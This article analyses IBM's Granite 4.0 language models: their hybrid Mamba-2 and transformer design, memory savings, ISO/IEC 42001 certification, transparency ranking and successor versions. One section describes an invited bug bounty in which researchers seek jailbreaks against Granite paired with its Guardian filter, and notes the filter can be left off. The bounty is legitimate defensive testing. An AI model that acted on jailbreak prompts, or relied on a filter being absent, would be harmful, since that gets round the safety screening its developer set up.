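# IBM Granite 4.0: hybrid Mamba-2 and transformer design, ISO/IEC 42001 certification and signed checkpoints

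## What IBM released in October 2025

Granite 4.0 is a family of small language models that the American technology company IBM released on 2 October 2025. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or write code. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) dates the start of the Granite line, which IBM aims at businesses, to 6 September 2023. IBM said three things set version 4.0 apart. The models have a hybrid design, which combines layers of a newer type, Mamba-2, with the transformer layers that most language models rely on. IBM is certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages its work on Granite. It also attached a digital signature to each model, so that users can check where the files came from and whether anyone has altered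 them. IBM has since released two more versions. It dropped the hybrid design in the first, Granite 4.1, but kept signing its models.

### Parameters, tokens and checkpoints

A language model consists mainly of parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model predicts text well. A 3B model has three billion parameters. The parameters have to stay in memory while the model runs, so their count is a rough guide to how much memory it needs. At 8-bit precision each parameter takes up one byte, so a 3B model needs about three gigabytes for its parameters alone.

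Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. IBM trained Granite 4.0 on samples of up to 512,000 tokens and tested it on tasks of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A long context requires memory in addition to what the parameters need, and the hybrid design is meant to reduce that additional memory.

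A checkpoint is the set of files in which a developer saves a model's parameters, settings and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) when training ends. Many companies keep their checkpoints on their own servers and let customers send text to the models over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the checkpoint and run it on their own machines ("weights" is another word for parameters). The licence determines what else they may do. IBM chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that, in VentureBeat's summary, lets developers and companies take, modify and deploy the models for their own commercial purposes. IBM calls Granite open source. "Open-weight" is a narrower term because it applies whether or not the training data and training code are also public.

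Two of the launch models are also mixtures of experts. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts splits part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. An early version of one Granite 4.0 model had 64 experts and 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion were active, meaning they were used for a given token. This design reduces computation, and therefore time and electricity. It does not reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need different experts, so all 7 billion parameters have to be in memory.

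### The four launch models

Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, the company's launch post, introduced four models. The H in three of the names marks the hybrids.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Design | Uses IBM had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 32B | 9B | Hybrid, mixture of experts | Agents that use several tools; customer support |
| Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | 7B | 1B | Hybrid, mixture of experts | Fast responses; local and edge devices |
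| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 3B | 3B | Hybrid, dense | As for H-Tiny |
| Granite-4.0-Micro | 3B | 3B | Conventional transformer, dense | As for H-Tiny, on software without hybrid support |

Unlike the other models, Micro is a conventional transformer. IBM included it because most software for running language models was designed for transformers, and some platforms could not yet run a hybrid. IBM had worked with several software projects before the launch, and the widely used vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers had fully optimised support for the hybrids from the first day. The hybrids also worked in llama.cpp and MLX, which many people use to run models on their own computers, but not yet at full speed. IBM published the Micro, Tiny and Small sizes in two variants. Base is the model after its main training, and Instruct is further trained to follow instructions.

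All of these models were small by the standards of 2025. Kate Soule, who leads product management for Granite, said in an interview with IBM's own magazine that companies often build a trial system on a very large model, then find it too slow and expensive to run for all their users. She said that complex reasoning would always need something bigger than Granite. The idea is that a large model plans and a small one carries out routine steps, such as looking up a document or making a function call (a structured request to another program). According to the same interview, a 3B model at 8-bit precision, with a context length of 128,000 tokens, takes up four gigabytes of memory, little enough for a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card.

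IBM trained all four models on samples from a single corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Its sources include Wikipedia, IBM's own 10-trillion-token GneissWeb dataset, the training dataset DataComp-LM and parts of another, TxT360. IBM then post-trained the models on synthetic and openly available data for code, mathematics, tool use, cybersecurity and other business tasks. Soule and Bergmann call the data "carefully curated, ethically acquired and enterprise-cleared". IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* says that staff avoided copyrighted content and websites hosted outside the United States and the European Union, filtered out hate speech and pirated material, and tagged each document with its licence status. All of this is IBM's own account.

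IBM attributes the improvement in accuracy over the previous generation, Granite 3.3, more to the data and training methods than to the new architecture. Its best evidence is Micro, which has the old architecture and fewer than half the parameters of Granite 3.3 8B but does significantly better in IBM's benchmarks.

IBM let selected business partners test the models before release. It named two of them, the accounting and consulting firm EY and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and said it would use the partners' feedback to improve later versions. IBM gave no figures from these tests in the launch post or the interview, so readers can conclude little from the two names beyond the fact that large firms were interested.

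### The three claims

At the start of the launch post, Soule and Bergmann wrote that Granite 4.0's hybrid architecture "greatly reduces memory requirements without sacrificing performance". They put the saving at over 70% for work with long inputs and several sessions at once. They called the Granite 4.0 releases "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification" and described a "novel practice of cryptographically signing all Granite 4 model checkpoints before release". They wrote that the certificate and signatures confirm the models' "adherence to internationally recognized best practices for security, governance and transparency".

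IBM worded the second claim differently in different places. Gauthier and Leist's separate announcement of the certificate, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, includes "major" in the headline, but the line below calls IBM the first open-source developer. The announcement also quotes the head of Schellman, the firm that did the audit, who called IBM "one of the first open-source AI model providers to be certified".

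### Before and after the launch

IBM first showed the new design in May 2025 with a preview of the Tiny model. In *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview*, Soule and Bergmann reported that the model had seen only 2.5 trillion of a planned 15 trillion or more training tokens, and they advised businesses not to use it yet. They expected to release Tiny, Small and Medium models that summer. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate came shortly before the launch. The launch post of 2 October dates it to "earlier this month", but the month had barely begun, so IBM may well have written the phrase in September.

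IBM did not release Medium at launch and now promised it by the end of 2025, along with Nano, a set of very small models with as few as 300 million parameters. It planned to release "Thinking" variants, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, in the autumn. Granite 3.2 and 3.3 had offered this as a mode that users could switch on or off. For 4.0, IBM decided to train separate models because it found that this made the Instruct models better at following instructions and the Thinking models better at complex reasoning.

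IBM clearly kept one of these promises, the one about Nano. Its *Granite 4.2 Language Models* page on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, also lists the company's other collections. On 1 December 2026, that list included Granite 4.0 Nano but no Medium model or Thinking variants of 4.0.

IBM released the next generation, Granite 4.1, on 29 April 2026 in sizes of 3B, 8B and 30B. These are dense models without Mamba-2 layers, a design that IBM considers simpler to adapt. They do not reason step by step, which IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* presents as an advantage for businesses that care about speed and cost per token. Four months later, IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* announced models in the same three sizes with built-in "thinking". The Polish technology publication iMagazine reported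 the release on 26 August in *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026). Customers who had waited for a reasoning model from the autumn of 2025 thus got one about ten months late, as part of Granite 4.2 and without the hybrid architecture.

### The bug bounty and the indemnity

IBM also tried to build buyers' trust in the models with a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for the flaws they find. It set up the programme with the security company HackerOne. The bounty is worth up to $100,000 in total, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*, though the launch post's wording could suggest that sum is the prize for a single discovery. Only invited researchers could take part. Their task was to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and IBM planned to turn successful attacks into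 training data for later models.

Researchers in the bounty program had to attack Granite with Granite Guardian switched on. Guardian is a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. IBM reasoned that customers should run the two together, and that people would learn little from attacks Guardian already stops. By IBM's own measurement, jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeed against the pair only 0.03% of the time. But Granite is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can run it without Guardian, and the bounty's results would be less informative about Granite used that way.

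The bug bounty results are not public, as far as IBM's and HackerOne's pages show. Both companies announced the programme before testing began. The November 2026 version of IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page covers the certificate, the signatures and the company's transparency ranking, but not what the bounty hunters found. Without figures for participants, successful attacks or payouts, the programme is evidence only that IBM was willing to have its models tested.

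Under the indemnity, IBM will cover a customer, without a cap, if a third party claims that text from a Granite model infringes its intellectual property. This applies only to content the customer generated on watsonx.ai, IBM's own development platform. A company that downloads H-Small from Hugging Face and runs it on its own servers is not covered, even though the model is the same. The restriction conflicts with a main reason to choose an open-weight model, which is the freedom to run it anywhere.

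### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

IBM's strongest outside endorsement came after the launch, from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities of how much AI companies disclose. In September or October 2025, Gauthier and Leist could cite a place in the top five. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), ranked IBM first with 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's three years. The average of the 13 companies was 41.

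*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 questions, each worth one point. It has 34 questions on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power, energy), 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and the company's policies afterwards. The highest scores in the three groups were 34, 28 and 33. These add up to 95, IBM's total, so all three must be IBM's. IBM therefore earned every point for what goes into a model, where the average company earned about 9. One of the points it missed was for disclosing the overlap between a model's training data and the tests used to evaluate it. No company disclosed this adequately, which is worth remembering when reading any developer's benchmark results, including IBM's.

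The index awards points for disclosure, whatever the content. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces IBM's submission, which earned a point for stating that IBM does not train Granite on the prompts of watsonx customers. A company that did train on such data could have earned the same point by naming its main sources. The index measures how much an outsider can learn about a model, so a weak or unsafe model can still score high.

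IBM was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers to score. Wan and colleagues found that these companies scored considerably higher than those that left the reports to the index team. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, which for IBM was Granite 3.3. The 95 points therefore apply to the generation before the hybrid models, and to Granite 4.0 only if IBM documented it as thoroughly.

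## How the hybrid of Mamba-2 and transformer layers works

IBM first claimed that Granite 4.0's hybrid design needs far less memory than a transformer and performs just as well. Simple arithmetic supports the memory claim, at least for long texts and several simultaneous users. The evidence on quality is more mixed, and IBM went back to a conventional transformer within seven months.

### Attention and its cache

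Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Mamba-2 replaces only the attention part.

For every token, attention computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The key labels the token, and the value holds the content that later tokens can use. For each new token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of each earlier token to get a relevance score. It then uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values. If a prompt contains a phone list and ends with a question about one name, attention can put almost all the weight on that entry and copy the number exactly.

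The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so software stores them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them at every step. A layer computes attention several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own parameters. In Granite, groups of heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache smaller.

A text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons, because there are twice as many tokens and each has, on average, twice as many predecessors. The cache only doubles. In the launch post, Soule and Bergmann wrote that the calculations a transformer must perform "(and store in memory)" quadruple when context doubles, which is right for computation but wrong for memory. Older software did store the full table of scores, which grows with the square of the length, but current software computes the table in small pieces and discards them.

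### The Mamba-2 layer

A Mamba-2 layer keeps no list of earlier tokens. It has a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, and updates it with each token. For a single channel of the layer, the update is:

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here t is the token's position in the text, and xₜ is the channel's input at that position, a single number. In Granite, the state hₜ is a column of 128 numbers, and hₜ₋₁ is the state one token earlier. The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. Bₜ, a column of 128 numbers, determines how the input enters the state. Cₜ, a row of 128 numbers, determines how the layer reads the state to produce its output, the single number yₜ. A layer has thousands of such channels.

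The layer computes aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from each token, a property called "selectivity". Earlier models of this kind used the same values for every token, so old information faded at the same rate whatever came next. After a hundred tokens, almost none of the original state remains if aₜ is 0.9 throughout, compared with about 90% if it is 0.999. A trained layer can therefore keep its state through filler and clear it when the subject changes.

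Every token takes the same amount of computation, so a text twice as long takes twice as much. The state is no larger after 100,000 tokens than after 100.

### Why combine the two

Mamba-2's fixed-size state is also its weakness, because a long text contains more detail than the state can hold. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) cites a proof that the length of text from which such a model can reliably retrieve facts grows at most in proportion to the size of its state.

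An NVIDIA-led study, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), measured the weakness in large models, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The researchers gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the length it had trained on, but the pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models began to fail at about 500. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right one, which the researchers called "fuzzy memory". The pure models also did badly at first on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when the prompt included five solved examples. More training narrowed Mamba-2's gap with the transformer on MMLU from 17 points after 1.1 trillion tokens to 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion, but it did not fix the phone-book problem.

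A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, beat a comparison transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. On 23 long-context tasks, it matched or slightly exceeded the transformer on average, though it struggled with three that required answers from several documents.

Hybrids were on the market by then. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) described Jamba, an AI21 Labs model with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and called it the first production-grade hybrid of its kind. At 256,000 tokens, its cache took up 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. IBM came to the design through Bamba, an earlier experimental hybrid that, according to Soule and Bergmann, informed much of Granite 4.0's architecture.

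### Granite's version

Granite's hybrids have nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. IBM's model cards, *Granite-4.0-H-Tiny* (2025) and *Granite-4.0-H-Small* (2025), give the same layout for all four launch models. The last row of the table is derived from the other rows.

| | Micro | H-Micro | H-Tiny | H-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
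| Key-value heads and their size | 8 × 64 | 8 × 64 | 4 × 128 | 8 × 128 |
| Experts (active per token) | none | none | 64 (6) | 72 (10) |
| Positional encoding | RoPE | none | none | none |
| KV cache per token, 16-bit | 80 KiB | 8 KiB | 8 KiB | 16 KiB |

In the NVIDIA-led study, Waleffe and colleagues got the best results in tests on small models when about 8% of layers were attention layers, counting feed-forward blocks as separate layers. Granite's share, counted the same way, is lower, at 5%.

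In H-Tiny and H-Small, a mixture-of-experts block follows every attention or Mamba-2 layer. Besides the experts that the router picks, each block has a shared expert that processes every token. IBM had not used shared experts before. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for all tokens so that the others can specialise. H-Micro has ordinary feed-forward blocks instead.

The hybrids also use no positional encoding. Attention alone treats the earlier tokens as an unordered set, so transformers add information about each token's position, usually with a method called RoPE. Models with RoPE can have trouble with texts longer than any they trained on. Mamba-2 reads tokens in order, so its output already reflects their positions, and IBM found that the attention layers didn't need positional encoding. Waleffe and colleagues had found the same with 840-million-parameter hybrids extended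 to 16,000 tokens. The version without RoPE averaged 53.4, and the two with it averaged 52.6 and 51.5.

Soule and Bergmann wrote that the context length could "theoretically" extend past the 128,000 tokens at which IBM tested the models. The absence of positional encoding removes one obstacle to longer contexts, but the cache of the four attention layers still grows with the text, and the Mamba-2 layers still have to compress more text into a state of the same size.

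### How much memory the hybrid saves

Using attention in fewer layers shrinks the key-value cache. Suppose a transformer has 40 attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in two bytes. For each token, a layer stores 8 × 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values, which takes 4 KiB. Forty layers need 160 KiB per token, or 20 GiB for a session of 131,072 tokens. If only four of the layers used attention, the cache would shrink to 2 GiB.

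The parameters take up the same space in both cases, about 16.4 GiB for a model with 8.8 billion parameters. All sessions share them, but each session has its own cache.

| Full-length sessions | Transformer | Hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4 GiB | 18.4 GiB | 49% |
| 3 | 76.4 GiB | 22.4 GiB | 71% |
| 8 | 176.4 GiB | 32.4 GiB | 82% |

The example leaves out the Mamba-2 state because it is too small to matter here. A hybrid as wide as H-Small needs about 72 MiB per session for this state if each head has 64 channels, the default that Waleffe and colleagues used.

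IBM's "over 70%" is therefore plausible for the case it describes, long inputs and several sessions at once. But with a single session of 4,096 tokens, the hybrid in the example saves only about 3%, because the parameters take up nearly all the memory. The Decoder's *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory* gives the saving as "up to 70 percent", which by this arithmetic is too low for heavy use.

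IBM illustrated the claim with a chart comparing H-Tiny's memory use with that of transformers. H-Tiny is a flattering choice because its cache is a twentieth the size of the one in the example, and the hybrid design accounts for only a factor of ten. The other factor of two comes from having half as many key-value heads. H-Tiny also has fewer parameters, 6.9 billion. Comparing it with an older transformer such as Granite 3.3 8B, IBM's baseline for accuracy in the launch post, would therefore combine the effect of Mamba-2 with that of a smaller model. Comparing Micro with H-Micro isolates the effect of the hybrid design better, because they have the same number and size of key-value heads. Their caches at 131,072 tokens are 10 GiB and 1 GiB respectively.

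Speed depends more on software. In its documentation, IBM promises inference twice as fast as with similar models, particularly with long contexts and many sessions. But a later, smaller hybrid, converted outside IBM for phones and similar devices, runs slower for its size than attention-only models, according to the notes to the conversion, *granite 4.0 h 1b*. The converted model can use only the main processor because the graphics software rejects some Mamba-2 operations.

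### What the four attention layers do

Later experiments show that hybrids depend on their few attention layers for retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a sentence in a long text and switched off attention in Jamba and two versions of Google's RecurrentGemma. Retrieval fell to zero, and repeating the text did not help. With only 15% of the attention heads kept, retrieval was almost perfect. They concluded that the recurrent layers (Mamba or similar layers with a fixed-size state) contribute nothing to retrieval.

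That conclusion went too far, because the experiment showed only that attention is necessary. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave two of the Granite 4.0 hybrids and models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. With all attention layers intact, removing just the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less. In the smaller Granite model, removing the recurrent layers just before the attention layer that does the lookup cut it to zero. These recurrent layers build the query, which describes what to look for, and attention then finds the match. When Zeng and colleagues replaced them in Granite with the corresponding layers from Qwen3.5, accuracy returned to between 92% and 94% without retraining either model.

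*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a similar division of labour on two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, recurrent layers carry "Alice" forward and an attention layer uses it to look up "garden". In some hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve a fact from their own state, though the effect was modest. Granite was excluded from that last test because it answered too few of the questions correctly.

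The recurrent state also has functions that attention does not. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two other hybrids an instruction such as "answer only in French", then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. Without the recurrent state, the models could still name the language but almost never answered in it. Without the cache, they followed the instruction with 70–80% of their usual accuracy but could not look up any facts.

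These results fit poorly with IBM's account that Mamba-2 handles the "global context" and attention handles the "local context", because the model relies on attention to recall exact facts from anywhere in the text.

### Does the hybrid cost quality?

The best comparison within Granite 4.0 is between Micro and H-Micro. Both have 3 billion parameters and 40 layers, and IBM trained them on the same corpus with the same methods, though they differ slightly in width. On the 25 benchmarks in the model cards, counting the three IFEval scores as one, each model wins 12 and they tie on one. Micro scores higher on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (72.5 to 69.4), on school mathematics (85.5 to 81.4 on GSM8K) and on tool calling (60.0 to 57.6). H-Micro scores higher on instruction following (84.3 to 82.3) and on multilingual mathematics (44.5 to 28.6 on MGSM).

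This is fair evidence that the hybrid loses little performance on ordinary tasks. But none of the 25 benchmarks tests recall from a long text, where a model with four attention layers is most likely to do worse. Scores on other tasks are a poor guide to recall. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 models under the same conditions and found that recall correlated only moderately with commonsense reasoning (0.70) and even less with general language modelling (0.54).

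In the most relevant controlled test outside Granite, a hybrid outperformed a transformer. In *M2RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models about the size of H-Tiny, with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.1 billion are active. They trained all the models on the same data in the same order. A hybrid with one attention layer in eight averaged 65.0% on ten short tasks, against 61.8% for the transformer. The training run was small, at 100 billion tokens, and one of the researchers did the work at a laboratory that IBM runs with MIT. A pure Mamba-2 model scored slightly higher than the hybrid, at 65.2%, so short tasks like these cannot show what the attention layers are for.

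### The return to a conventional transformer

Granite 4.1, released in April 2026, has attention in every layer and uses RoPE. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* reports that the 8B model consistently matches or outperforms H-Small, which has four times as many parameters. IBM Research also considers the simpler architecture more flexible for fine-tuning (further training for a customer's own tasks).

IBM's claim roughly holds for the benchmarks in its chart, but the full tables are less one-sided. Of the 25 benchmarks in both sets of results, the new 8B model leads on 11 and H-Small on 14. Many of H-Small's leads are tiny, but some are larger, such as 46.2 to 35.0 on the programming test BigCodeBench and 78.4 to 73.8 on MMLU. The 8B model has large leads in mathematics and on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers (69.0 to 46.5).

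The comparison does not show that transformers are better than hybrids either, because IBM also changed the training. It used new data, about 15 trillion tokens in five phases, and added four stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. H-Small was also a mixture of experts, while the new model is dense. Training alone can make a large difference. Granite 4.1 3B has the same architecture and layer dimensions as the old Micro, but its score on DeepMind's mathematics test rose from 44.6 to 64.6, and its MGSM score from 28.6 to 70.0.

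Granite 4.1 8B returns to attention, which brings back the large cache. It has the same attention layout as the illustrative transformer, so the cache alone takes 20 GiB for one session of 131,072 tokens. H-Small's cache takes only 2 GiB for the same session, but its 32 billion parameters take up about 60 GiB. Granite 4.1 8B therefore needs less total memory for one or two such sessions, and H-Small needs less for three or more. The change benefits companies with short prompts or few users, but may not benefit those that process many long documents at once.

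IBM kept the transformer design in August 2026 with another dense family, described in IBM's *Granite 4.2*. IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B* lists 8 key-value heads and RoPE, as before. According to IBM (2026), the 8B model is a further-trained version of Granite 4.1's base model. The key-value cache matters more for a reasoning model like this one because every token of its step-by-step reasoning takes up space in the cache.

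Other developers have chosen different hybrid designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in 2026, is a hybrid in all the sizes that Zeng and colleagues studied. Instead of Mamba-2, it uses Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. It has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, a much larger share than in Granite 4.0.

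## What the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

IBM also claimed that the Granite 4.0 models were the first open models with ISO 42001 certification. The certificate covers how IBM manages its work on Granite, not the models themselves. Whether IBM came first depends on the definition, because two other developers of open-weight models had announced certificates about a year earlier.

### What the standard requires

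An AI management system (AIMS) is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies what such a system must include. Management must decide which activities the system covers, adopt a policy and name the people responsible. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people and society, choose measures to address them, and keep records of all this. It must also monitor the results, audit itself and correct problems.

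An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, which are specific measures grouped under nine objectives. They cover areas such as impact assessment, data management and the life cycle of an AI system. An organisation selects the controls that fit its risks and must justify leaving any out.

The standard sets no pass mark for a model. Suppose IBM found, shortly before a release, that a new model answered more dangerous requests than the previous one. The standard would require IBM to make someone responsible for the release decision, assess the risk by criteria it had already set, and record the outcome. IBM could still release the model if the risk fell within its own limits.

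### Auditors and accreditation

ISO and IEC write the standard, but private certification bodies inspect companies and issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Schellman, which audited IBM, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. An accreditation body reviews an auditor's procedures and the competence of its staff, and watches it carry out an audit. It repeats this process every year, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at Schellman.

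Unaccredited certificates also exist, issued by firms that nobody has checked in this way. Sigman complains of an organisation that claimed to be the first with ISO 42001 certification before even the final draft of the standard was out. The distinction is real, though Schellman has an interest in it because it sells accredited certificates.

Bodies that certify any kind of management system follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. IEC (2025) says the new standard is meant to help these bodies demonstrate "competence, consistency and reliability". ANAB had recognised Schellman for ISO 42001 audits in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. IBM's audit took place around the time the standard was published, and IBM's announcement does not mention it.

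The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor reads the policies and other documents to see whether the system is ready for a full audit. In Stage 2, which typically takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, observes processes and collects evidence to test whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The organisation has to deal with any nonconformities the auditor finds (requirements it does not meet) before it gets the certificate.

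A certificate is valid for three years. In the second and third years, the auditor returns for a surveillance audit, a shorter review of only a sample of the controls. Renewing the certificate then requires a full audit.

### IBM's audit

IBM has given slightly different accounts of how long its audit took. In the announcement, Gauthier and Leist wrote that the process took "under three months" and ended with "zero non-conformities". In the launch post, Soule and Bergmann called it an "extensive, months-long external audit". Both can be true if the process took, say, ten weeks. But by Sigman's figures the two stages together usually take less than a month, so much of that time probably went on preparation, waiting and paperwork.

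The difference over nonconformities matters more. Auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it casts doubt on whether the management system works, and minor if it is a more limited lapse. *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, a later post for developers by Le Hors and Leist, reported "zero major non-conformities". This is consistent with the announcement, which Leist also helped write, because an audit with no findings has no major ones. But the post's wording leaves room for minor findings. These would not have prevented certification, and IBM's public statements do not settle whether there were any.

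The announcement describes the scope as the AI management system of IBM Granite and states that the certification applies to Granite language models. It does not claim certification for IBM's other AI products or for the watsonx platform as a whole. It also does not list the controls IBM selected or the offices and teams Schellman visited.

IBM still describes the Granite management system as certified in the November 2026 version of its trust page. The page has no copy of the certificate, no expiry date and no surveillance result. Anthropic, by comparison, put its certificate on a public trust site. On the usual three-year cycle, IBM's first surveillance audit would have been due in about September or October 2026, and the certificate would expire in the autumn of 2028. IBM's use of the present tense suggests that the certificate is still valid, but it is weak evidence that the audit has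 taken place or of how it went.

### Certifying a system and certifying a model

IBM described the certificate accurately in some places and loosely in others. Gauthier and Leist correctly wrote that it covers the management system. Soule and Bergmann wrote of certified "open models" and, later in the same post, of an "open language model family" that had received "accreditation". The second description has two mistakes, because Schellman assessed a management system, not a model family, and it is the auditor that holds accreditation. Soule also told IBM's magazine that the largest Granite 4.0 model "comes ISO certified". The looser wording spread to the press, where Crouse reported that the Granite 4.0 models "are ISO 42001 certified".

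An auditor may check that IBM tests its models and acts on the results, but that doesn't show that the results are good, or equally good for every model. Readers could easily take the certification to mean that someone had tested the models and found them safe. Soule and Bergmann encourage that reading when they say that organisations can build with Granite 4.0 "even in high-stakes contexts".

IBM's own figures for the next generation, Granite 4.1, illustrate the problem. The three sizes came from the same developer and the same training pipeline, and IBM's certificate applies to its management of all of them. IBM published their scores on three sets of safety tests, where higher is better:

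| Model | Tulu 3 safety average | AttaQ | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 66.84 | 81.88 | 93.95 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 75.57 | 81.19 | 95.80 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 78.19 | 85.76 | 96.41 |

SALAD-Bench and AttaQ consist of questions meant to draw out harmful answers. The Tulu 3 figure is an average over several safety tests, including jailbreaks. The 8B model is almost nine points ahead of the 3B model on the Tulu 3 average but slightly behind it on AttaQ. A company choosing between the two for a customer-service chatbot would want to know this, but couldn't learn it from the certificate, which is the same for both.

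The gap does not mean that IBM's management system failed. Small models often do worse on such tests, and a well-run developer may knowingly release one with a lower score for uses where the risk is acceptable. IBM took these measurements itself. They show how much models from one pipeline can differ, but a buyer would still need independent tests, preferably on requests like those its users will make.

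### What the certificate is worth

The case for certification is that outsiders have few other ways to learn about a company's internal processes. IBM says, for example, that it tracks the origin and licence status of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. A user who downloads Granite cannot check this, because the model's parameters do not reveal which records IBM kept. An auditor can ask to see the records and question the staff who maintain them. Auditors also return, so a company that writes good policies for the first audit and then ignores them runs some risk of losing its certificate.

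Certificates also save buyers work. Large companies send suppliers long questionnaires about AI risk, and an accredited certificate provides some of the answers in a standard form. Some buyers require one. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires ISO 42001 certification from suppliers in its security and privacy programme whose use of AI is high-risk. The think tank CEPA quotes Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia, who said that standards gave the company "structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy".

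CEPA also says that a certificate doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will be accurate or unbiased, or that nobody can misuse it. Because Granite is an open-weight model, customers can run it on their own machines, where IBM can't monitor its use or change the model if something goes wrong, as it could on its own servers. The customer has to do the monitoring, and IBM's certificate is no evidence of how well the customer does it.

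The public doesn't see what the auditor saw, whereas IBM earned its points on the transparency index for disclosure. IBM has since disclosed some of its practices through a set of minimum requirements for open-source AI projects, introduced by Le Hors and Leist. IBM based the requirements and their checklist on the practices behind Granite's management system and published them on GitHub. Other developers can use and criticise the list, but it describes good practice rather than how IBM performed.

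### Was Granite first?

David Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, called Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar" in the company's announcement, but two earlier certificates make that claim doubtful.

The China Quality Certification Centre (CQC) certified Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, on 28 August 2024. CQC (2024) called the certificate the first for ISO 42001 from IQNET, an international network of certification bodies. AI21 Labs, the Israeli developer of the Jamba hybrids, had announced its own certificate by November 2024. According to AI21 Labs' *ISO 42001*, it covers all the company's products, including Jamba.

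| | Alibaba Cloud | AI21 Labs | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 August 2024 | By November 2024 | September or October 2025 |
| Certification body | CQC | Not named in the announcement | Schellman |
| Accreditation | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | ANAB |
| Scope as announced | The company, with no details | Whole portfolio, including Jamba | Management system for Granite language models |
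| Licence of the open models | Apache 2.0 for most Qwen2 models | Apache 2.0 for the first Jamba, AI21's own licence for Jamba 1.5 | Apache 2.0 |

The claim is false if it is about companies, because Alibaba had already released open-weight models when it received its certificate, more than a year before IBM. AI21 is much smaller and might not count as "major", the word IBM uses in its headline, but Alibaba does.

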